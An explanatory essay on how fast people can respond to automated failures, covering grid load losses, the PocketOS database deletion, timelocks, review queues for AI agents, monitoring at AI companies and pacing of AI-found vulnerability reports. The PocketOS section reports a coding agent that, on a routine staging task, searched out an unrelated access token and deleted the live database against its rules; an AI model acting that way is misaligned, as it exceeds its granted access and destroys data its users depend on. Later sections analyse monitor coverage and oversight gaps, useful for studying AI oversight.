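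A larger loss of demand followed on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts it at about 3,800 MW, the largest that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. A preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility, shows that demand fell in two steps. Twenty-four seconds after the line failed, it had fallen by about 2,970 MW. The voltage then rose, and 67 seconds later this caused a further loss of roughly 1,100 MW. Dominion's equipment and operators had just over a minute to lower the voltage and prevent the second loss, but a capacitor bank in Ashburn disconnected only as that loss was happening.

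PJM brought supply and demand back within their limits in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. That deadline applies to recovery, so an operator can meet it without having had any chance to prevent the loss. PJM quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of its operating committee, as saying that the data centres "are disconnecting too early".

Since the 2024 event, NERC has asked grid companies to do more, but it has not yet required data centres to stay connected. In May 2026 it issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The actions include collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent, and setting up direct communication with data centre operators. Grid companies had to report their progress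 by August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that demand can drop within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

Binding standards are on the way and would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC's draft criteria in May had set the thresholds at 20 MW and 60 kV. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposal to federal regulators in November. This first phase covers connection requirements and data, as Wharton described the plan in August. NERC expects to add a minimum for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a dip, in 2027.

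Texas has moved faster, with a ride-through rule in force since 1 August 2026. Cooper (2026) says in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to meet the Texas rule are about to start operating. Cooper runs ON.energy, a power-equipment company that stands to gain from such rules.

### The PocketOS deletion

Engineers can replace a faulty file with the previous version only if they still have it. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, and appeared to delete the backups too.

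In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, describes using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). When a credential did not match, the agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single deletion request.

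Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, it deleted the volume, which held the live database. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so these seemed to be gone too, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing data from payments, calendars and emails.

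Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway had separate disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that, as both men told ABC News, the company restored the data within 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) puts the time at about an hour. By either account, most of the delay came before the technical work began. An owner who does not know that a copy exists, or cannot reach the person able to restore it, needs far longer than the repair takes.

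The deletion most likely happened on 24 April, because Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April, but Leib's wording implies 25 April, and the OECD files its entry on the incident under 27 April.

### What the token permitted

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. But it gave access to his whole Railway account, including the power to delete volumes, and he says nothing warned him of this when he created it. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, responds that customers could already limit a token to one project, but concedes that the company had not made this option obvious. The two accounts are compatible, because Crane's complaint is that no token could be limited to certain operations, and a token for a single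 project could still have allowed both adding a domain and deleting a database.

The token therefore permitted the deletion, but Crane had not authorised it. He had given the agent a task in the test environment, and its written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied that it had found the access itself. He was still responsible for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it.

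Narrower tokens would have helped, but a fully authorised user can lose data the same way. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface while fixing a fault (*Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent. If the customer had used Railway's website, the company would have emailed a link for restoring the data and waited 48 hours before deleting it.

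### Delayed deletion

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour wait to deletion requests from programs. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers create tokens. Railway's software schedules the permanent deletion for two days after the request, and the owner can cancel it at any point before then. Crane had no warning and only nine seconds to react, but he noticed the loss within ten minutes. With a working undo link, he would have had almost two days left to cancel the deletion.

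How quickly an owner notices a pending deletion depends partly on whether the data stays accessible during the waiting period. If the provider cuts off access at once, programs that need the data fail and people soon find out, but a mistaken deletion then causes an outage. If the data stays in use until the last moment, nothing breaks, and the owner may miss the email and learn of the deletion only when it is final. Owners may also notice too late if the period falls over a weekend, since 48 hours from Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before staff at many companies return to work.

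Crane wanted a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This could stop a mistaken deletion before it causes an outage. But a confirmation interrupts someone for every deletion, including the many correct ones, whereas a waiting period needs a person only when something has gone wrong. People who must approve too many requests stop reading them carefully. Confirmations also block scripts that delete temporary data overnight.

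Because of the delay, the provider must store unwanted data for longer, which can be a problem when a customer has a legal duty to erase personal information quickly. Providers may therefore offer immediate deletion. If an agent can request it with the same token it uses for ordinary deletion, the agent can skip the wait, so immediate deletion should require a separate credential that the agent does not hold.

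### Timelocks

Some financial services that run on blockchains require a waiting period before their rules change. These services consist of programs stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Holders of a service's tokens vote on changes to the programs, and a program called a timelock holds an approved change for a minimum period before anyone can apply it.

Compound, a lending service, has a widely copied timelock. Once a proposal passes, the timelock records the exact instructions and a time at least two days ahead, and rejects any attempt to run them before then. Anyone can read the instructions in the meantime, and users who dislike them can withdraw their money. If nobody applies the change within 14 days of the set time, it expires. Shortening the delay must also go through the timelock, so an attacker cannot remove the wait and then act at once.

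The delay also applies to repairs. In September 2021, an error in a change that Compound's voters had approved caused the service to start paying out far too many reward tokens. Developers soon found the error, but any fix had to go through a process of about seven days, including the vote and the timelock. Meanwhile, tokens worth tens of millions of dollars were at risk.

Beanstalk, another such service, had an emergency route that let a proposal take effect immediately if it was at least a day old and two-thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a public proposal to transfer the service's funds and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to gain the necessary votes, applied the proposal, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. People had little reason to act during the day's wait because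 the proposal seemed unlikely to pass, and once it had the votes, they had no time to respond. A waiting period protects users best when it starts after the decisive vote.

### When waiting does harm

A slow security fix gives attackers more time. In a public system such as a blockchain, the pending fix may also reveal the weakness before it takes effect. The same problem arises when researchers set deadlines for publishing software flaws. Cloudflare sends out its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and a 20-minute observation period would leave most of its network several versions behind.

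The more active attackers are, the stronger the case for releasing a security fix to everyone at once instead of in stages. Suppose a fix has a 1 per cent chance of causing a 40-minute outage. Releasing it to everyone at once causes an average of 0.4 minutes of outage per user. Staging it avoids nearly all of that outage but leaves users unprotected for an average of 30 minutes longer. If attackers break into one user in 100,000 every hour, they break into one in 200,000 during the extra half hour. Immediate release is then worthwhile only if a break-in is at least as bad as 80,000 minutes of outage, or about 56 days. If attackers break into one user in 1,000 every hour, that threshold falls to about 13 hours.

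Companies can also make security fixes less urgent. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a weakness matters more than how fast a company patches it. If other defences limit what an intruder can reach, the company has time to test the patch on a small group first.

Protective equipment on a power grid cannot act in stages or wait for approval. The switches in Virginia cleared the first fault in 42 milliseconds, and a data centre's backup battery would be useless if it started a minute late. But how fast equipment disconnects and how long it stays disconnected are separate settings. Batteries that switch the data centre back to grid power when the voltage recovers protect the computers and leave grid operators little to correct. Reconnecting thousands of megawatts at once can also cause trouble, so NERC recommends agreeing in advance how quickly large users may reconnect.

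Operators can restrict what an emergency exception allows. Compound has a "pause guardian" that can suspend new loans and deposits immediately, without a vote or a timelock. The guardian cannot take users' money or stop them from withdrawing it, and only the normal process can lift the suspension. If the guardian makes a mistake, business stops for a while, but users keep their funds. Google's red button was similarly limited to turning off the faulty part.

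An exception should also cover only the urgent change itself. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, as ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage November 18, 2025* notes. Its engineers were protecting customers against a newly published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. They released the main protective change gradually, but then made a minor supporting change through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. That change, which turned off an internal testing tool that was getting in the way, triggered an old bug, and about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for some 25 minutes. Cloudflare then committed to staged rollouts for configuration changes as well.

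Emergency changes can also outlast the emergency. During the November outage, some Cloudflare customers routed their traffic around the company, which kept their websites available but removed Cloudflare's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for such companies, including who approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. If emergency changes expired automatically, there would be less need to plan their removal, because someone would have to justify keeping them.

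An AI agent that can decide what counts as an emergency effectively has no waiting period. The PocketOS agent treated the deletion as a fix for a credential problem, and it might have marked the request as urgent if the system had allowed it. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to control emergency exceptions to the waiting period.

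## Agents that outpace human reviewers

A waiting period protects people only if someone examines the pending change before the period ends. When AI agents produce changes faster than people can check them, the unchecked changes form a queue, and the time each one spends there adds to the time people need to respond.

### Review as a queue

Suppose one reviewer handles 10 items an hour on average, so her review capacity is 10 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, items arrive at random moments, review times also vary at random, and she takes the items in order. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is then:

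average time in hours = 1 ÷ (items she can review per hour − items that arrive per hour)

The last column below matters if each item takes effect automatically after an hour.

| Items arriving per hour | Average time until reviewed | Items that take more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 90% |
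| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

The review takes six minutes on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. Delays appear well before she reaches her capacity because she cannot use idle time to review items that haven't arrived yet. She is idle for a fifth of the time with 8 arrivals an hour but only a twentieth with 9.5, so she takes much longer to clear each burst of work. The average time therefore quadruples when the workload rises by less than a fifth. At 12 arrivals an hour she never catches up, and after a 40-hour week she is 80 items behind.

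Agents can make this worse by submitting work in bursts. If eight items arrive together once an hour on average, instead of one by one, the average time rises from 30 minutes to 2 hours and 15 minutes. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average from two hours to about eight minutes. Each reviewer would be idle about half the time, and an employer might mistake this spare capacity for waste.

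The number of items to review can also grow faster than an employer can train reviewers. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A reviewer who can check 10 items an hour can easily keep up with 5, but if her load grew eightfold, 40 would arrive every hour and her backlog would grow by 30 an hour. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

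### How much people review inside AI companies

An agent can cause harm without submitting any code, so AI companies also check what their agents do along the way. Software called a monitor reads transcripts of the agents' work and flags those that look harmful. In November 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what companies have disclosed about this monitoring. It reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

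On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag one or two of every thousand agent transcripts. Given the number of flags, the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, or about one in a million at most. Pistillo and colleagues get this ratio by combining the number of flags in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* with the number of human reviews in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A blog post about the risk report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also gives about 50 reviews a week. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 records of its internal coding agents' work went to a person.

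Anthropic's software filters out likely false alarms before anyone sees them, so the low rates may mean that few transcripts deserve a person's attention, rather than that the reviewers are overloaded. That depends on how often the filter discards a real problem. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which software summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them. If only one flag in 1,000 were real, there would still be 100 real problems a week, and at least half of them would never reach a person.

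Reading everything is not a realistic alternative. At one minute each, 50 million transcripts a week would occupy about 21,000 people full time.

### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report their "time-to-review-and-patch", the time from an agent's action until people have dealt with the problem. It is the sum of the delays before the monitor flags the action, before a person starts to review the flag, and before that person's response takes effect. They apply it to an incident that OpenAI disclosed:

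| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the agent's action to the flag | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of the review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of the review to the end of the run | 2.5 hours |
| Total | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes |

Almost 90 per cent of the total time passed after a person had opened the case. A shorter queue would have saved three minutes at most, while letting the reviewer pause the agent before investigating could have saved far more. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's documents suggest that reviewers should either quickly dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Meeting that target would have cut the total to 48 minutes.

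Time-to-review-and-patch roughly corresponds to the "time needed" term in the reaction margin formula. It doesn't include the time available, so it isn't enough to determine whether 2 hours and 48 minutes was soon enough. Stopping an agent that is slowly wasting computing time may prevent most of the loss even after three hours. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and in a case like that the response would come too late even if a person acted the moment the flag appeared.

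Anthropic has reported that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days for recently deployed models. Reviews at that pace can reveal patterns and help engineers correct the next version, but they will rarely stop an action in progress.

The longest delay in responding to a problem can be the time before anyone notices it. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic's own account indicates that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing transcripts of its model evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A company that measured its response time from when a problem was flagged, instead of from when the AI acted, would leave out those months.

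Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to treat a sudden increase in time-to-review-and-patch as an alarm, because it may mean that reviewers have more flags than they can handle. In their example, one incident produces 5,000 flags, which would take reviewers almost two years to clear at 50 a week.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people review 50 flags in an ordinary week but could review more. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. Ten people working full time, at half an hour per flag, would finish in about six weeks. Many of the flags would probably have the same cause, so stopping a single run might settle hundreds of them. But if reviewers had to check the flags one by one, six weeks would still be much too long to leave the agents working.

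A company could make its figures look better by letting AI agents close flags without human involvement, so Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report those flags separately.

### What overload does to judgement

A reviewer who falls behind can clear the queue by reading less carefully. She may appear to handle 20 items an hour, although she can examine only 10 properly. A manager who looks only at the backlog will think she has caught up.

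In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. One such effect is "approval fatigue", the inattention that comes from approving too many requests. They suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex.

Research on fatigue from repeated alerts began long before AI agents. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017), cited by Mitchell and colleagues, studied primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended care during appointments. With each additional reminder in an appointment, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Overloaded clinicians ignored the reminders, whereas overloaded reviewers of AI agents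 tend to approve what the agents propose, but both groups choose the response that lets them carry on with their work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agent secretly promoted one option, and they chose it 86 per cent of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

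*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that tested ways to reduce people's tendency to accept an AI's wrong suggestions. Participants who had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, or had to wait for it, accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received it straight away with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this tendency most.

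Such designs also take up review time. If a reviewer needs an extra minute to record her own view before each six-minute review, her capacity falls from 10 items an hour to about 8.6. If 8 items arrive each hour, the average time until an item is reviewed then rises from 30 minutes to 1 hour and 45 minutes. An employer who wants more careful decisions therefore has to send the reviewer fewer items or hire more reviewers.

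People may also lose the skill they need to judge the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish medical centres. Doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4 per cent of these before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain part of the fall.

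Programmers face a similar risk when they stop writing code themselves. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time on routine work but fail in the unusual cases where a person's judgement matters most.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users only have to evaluate results, whereas agent users must authorise actions while keeping track of a changing plan. The difference is real, but much of their evidence about agents comes from developers' own accounts, and it is too early to know how far people will adapt.

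### Open-source code and conference papers

Almost anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. An AI agent can write a plausible change in minutes, while a maintainer may need an hour to find out whether it is correct. If 20 strangers each spend five minutes producing a change, reviewing the changes can take half of a maintainer's working week. Reports of software flaws found by AI also take up maintainers' time.

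LLVM, a project that develops widely used programming tools, requires contributors to read and review AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone else to do so. Under its policy, a contribution should also be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. A maintainer cannot easily check whether a contributor has read the code, but can ask questions about it and close the proposal if the answers are poor.

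Academic reviewers are under similar pressure. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for the 2027 conference limit each author to five submissions, make all submissions public with the authors' names, and require a video for each in which an author explains the work. In November 2026, the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

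The limit did not stop the total from doubling, because it applies to each author and most authors probably had fewer than five papers to submit. If every paper gets three reviews, reviewers have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. Without the limit there might have been even more. The video may help because it takes each author some time to make and gives reviewers a quick sign of whether the author understands the proof.

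### Ways to reduce the load

A limit on submissions works better if it covers everything that goes to the same reviewers. With a limit of three pending items per agent, the roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026 could together have had 90,000 items pending. If a company instead limits the whole queue to five pending items, a new item takes at most about half an hour on average, however many agents there are. But important work may have to wait to enter the queue, so somebody has to decide which items enter first.

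With batching, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes at once, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend because it makes the changes easier to evaluate. Batching saves time only if the reviewer can check the batch faster than the separate items. In the earlier example, eight items that arrive together take 2 hours and 15 minutes on average. If she can check all eight in 20 minutes because they share the same background, the average falls back to 30 minutes. The agent must also hold back the changes until she has finished, or she will be reviewing actions that have already taken effect.

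Smaller changes are easier to understand and to reverse. They also make review times more even, which shortens the queue. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time from submission to finished review, at 9.5 arrivals an hour, would fall from two hours to just over one. But an agent that splits one large change into 20 pieces may create more work in total, and each piece can look harmless even when the whole change is harmful.

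When reviewers can't check everything, they can choose items by risk. Suppose 100 items arrive each hour, two of them are faulty, and the reviewer has time for eight. If she picks at random, she will see a faulty item about once every six hours. If a risk score places half of the faulty items among the eight riskiest, she will see one every hour. She should still check some low-risk items at random, because otherwise nobody will find out what the score misses. Sampling suits actions that people can reverse, but it is a poor safeguard for permanent deletions, since most of those would go ahead unchecked.

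An agent can wait for approval before taking an action that nobody can undo. Reviewers then have as long as they need, so a long queue delays actions but doesn't let harmful ones through unreviewed. This works only if the agent does not act while a request is unanswered. An agent that proceeds after an hour without a reply gives an overloaded reviewer no more time than a deletion scheduled an hour ahead would.

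Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for human input. Competing companies have a strong incentive to remove these waits, and a reviewer who knows an agent is idle may approve its request too quickly. Agents can lose less time by doing other work in the meantime and waiting only before irreversible steps.

A company can also let software stop an agent before a person has looked at the case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check the company built for its model evaluations, which blocks certain attempted actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The person doesn't have to act quickly, because the agent has already stopped. If the check stops a task by mistake, the evaluation loses some time.

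### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI reviewers are the only remedy here that can grow as fast as the agents' output. They can read tens of millions of transcripts a week, work at night and give the last item the same attention as the first. They can also start immediately. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitors examine a complete conversation within about 30 minutes of its end, much faster than a person with a long queue could. An AI reviewer that makes more mistakes than a careful person may still prevent more harm, because the person would never see most of the items.

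An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of all faults, both miss slightly more than 5 per cent. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would catch few of the remaining faults, because almost all of them lie in that blind spot.

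A reviewer built on a different model may have different blind spots, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. Conventional software can check things that need no judgement, such as whether an agent changed a file outside its task. People can read a random sample of what the AI reviewers approved, including transcripts that no monitor flagged. Tests with deliberately planted flaws can show how much the AI and human reviewers miss together.

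AI review can also move the overload to a later stage. At Anthropic, monitors that flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand already produce 100,000 flags a week. Companies then use more AI to filter the flags, and any blind spot in that filter affects which cases people see. People can keep an independent check only if some of the transcripts they read bypass these filters.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

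The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not specify how quickly people must be able to respond. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interrupt a system, understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

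Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 sets no deadline for a review or an intervention and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A stop button that works instantly could meet the requirement to interrupt a system even if staff need three hours to decide whether to press it. A regulator could object that such oversight is ineffective, but could not cite a specific time limit.

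A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that their overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules give little indication of whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as certain systems in education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A coding agent that an AI company uses internally would usually fall outside Article 14, however many changes it submits for review.

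The technical standards developers use to show compliance could supply the missing numbers. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver's reaction time in tenths of a second, but no single figure would suit both a system that marks exams and one that controls a machine. A standard could instead require each developer to state how long an overseer has before harm becomes irreversible, and how many cases one person can examine in that time.

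## Pacing vulnerability reports to maintainers

Anthropic's models search open-source software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. The maintainers of each project then have to fix them. Anthropic has promised to match the pace of its reports to what the maintainers can handle.

Researchers who find such flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, allow a set time for a fix, known as a patch, and then publish the details. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to use the flaw while maintainers work on it. The deadline, which has usually been 90 days, pressures maintainers who might otherwise leave the flaw in place, and publication lets users protect themselves.

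Maintainers and users each have a separate period in which to react. Maintainers have from the private report until publication to check the report, write and test a patch, and release it. Users can rarely act until a patch or warning appears, and then must install the patch before an attacker uses the flaw against them.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to pacing its submissions "to what maintainers can actually absorb". Before sending a large volume of findings to one project, Anthropic will try to agree on a pace that the maintainer can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt from pacing. Anthropic aims to publish those after seven days, or 14 if a maintainer working on a fix asks for more time.

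The policy does not define what counts as a large volume of reports, and it requires Anthropic to seek an agreement but not to reach one. It also covers only Anthropic's own reports. A maintainer who agrees to take five reports a week from Anthropic may still get 20 from other people.

While keeping this promise, Anthropic is cutting the time maintainers have for each report. Its new deadlines apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

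| | Before | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also offers to negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

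With a shorter deadline, maintainers can handle fewer reports at once. A maintainer who can fix one serious flaw every three days could take 30 at once under the old 90-day deadline, but only ten under the new 30-day one. Some maintainers could not meet even the old deadline, and Anthropic is giving them another 30 days to deal with serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

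### Reports and patches so far

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard, where "disclosed" means reported privately to maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 | +2 |
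| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

The daily report count is probably too low as a measure of maintainers' work. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered its November totals after discovering that many findings duplicated others it had reported. Maintainers had to deal with the duplicates too.

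The figure for patches may also be too low. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to search for these fixes but may miss some, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May update on a programme to secure important software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Other reports will never lead to a patch, because the flaw isn't real or the maintainer decides it doesn't matter for the project.

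In May, Anthropic could also point out that most reports were still within their 90 days, but by November every report from before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those 1,596 reports, 967 would still have no known patch. Some of those could be duplicates or false alarms, but Anthropic said in May that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

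### Human checking as a brake

So far, the people sending vulnerability reports have done much to limit how many reach maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Anthropic says it held back many of the rest because of limited capacity.

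The backlog of findings awaiting human review is also growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave the early October totals as over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. The models had therefore added nearly 9,000 candidates in about a month, while the firms had reviewed a few hundred.

Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports, almost two-thirds of the total, straight to maintainers without this independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. According to the dashboard, these reports may include false positives, so maintainers do some of the checking that the security firms would otherwise have done. In May, Anthropic called 1,129 such reports "unvetted", although it states in its policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding.

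Because checking is slow, it is hard to know how much the promise to pace reports achieves by itself. If AI could check findings as reliably as the security firms do, Anthropic could send out tens of thousands more within weeks. Only the promise would then keep maintainers from receiving reports faster than they could fix the vulnerabilities.

### What maintainers say

Anthropic wrote in its May update that several maintainers were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The update also says that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average may cover only finished patches. If so, it leaves out 455 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, and it is weak evidence that a 30-day deadline is generous.

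Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, and still leads its development. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Most were long, detailed and better than ever, so he could not dismiss them quickly. For each one, he checks the claim, judges its severity, writes a patch, finds out when the flaw first appeared, drafts a public advisory and corresponds with the person who reported it. He wrote, "I work more than I've done before, but the flood keeps coming," and said his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

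If only Anthropic had paced its reports, that would hardly have helped him, because the first scan of curl with Mythos found just one low-severity flaw and the many other reports he received came from elsewhere.

More than twenty other projects confirmed the trend in an informal poll that Stenberg describes in *Daniel's week* (2026). *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes another maintainer, Jeremy Stanley, on the "seemingly unending deluge of vulnerability reports" from researchers using AI. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that AI had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

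Curl's maintainers eventually set their own pace by refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, wrote that this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they had neglected. Support for paying customers continued, and no emergency interrupted the break.

Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage, but accepted that he could not yet know. The maintainers later brought a release forward to 14 October to fix 22 flaws, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. If a researcher had found that flaw on 1 July, the pause would have delayed the report by a month.

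### Time to fix and time exposed

Attackers keep looking for a flaw while maintainers wait to hear about it or work on a patch. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg warned that attackers can easily find as many problems with the same tools, before projects have time to respond. Anthropic gives this risk as its main reason for shortening the deadlines. A 90-day wait made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but the company says it now sees more cases in which different people find the same flaw.

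How short the deadline should be depends on how often that happens, and Anthropic's announcement gives no rate. If attackers have the same chance of finding a flaw each day, then:

chance that attackers find it before the patch = 1 − (1 − daily chance)^(days until the patch)

Suppose maintainers with a 90-day deadline release a patch on day 60. With a 30-day deadline, some of them hurry and finish on day 25. The others still need 60 days, so attackers learn of the flaw when it is published on day 30, before the patch is ready. The last column below shows how many maintainers must meet the 30-day deadline for it to reduce the number of flaws that attackers know about before a patch is released.

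| Daily chance of discovery | Attackers find it before day 25 | Attackers find it before day 60 | Maintainers who must meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 97% |
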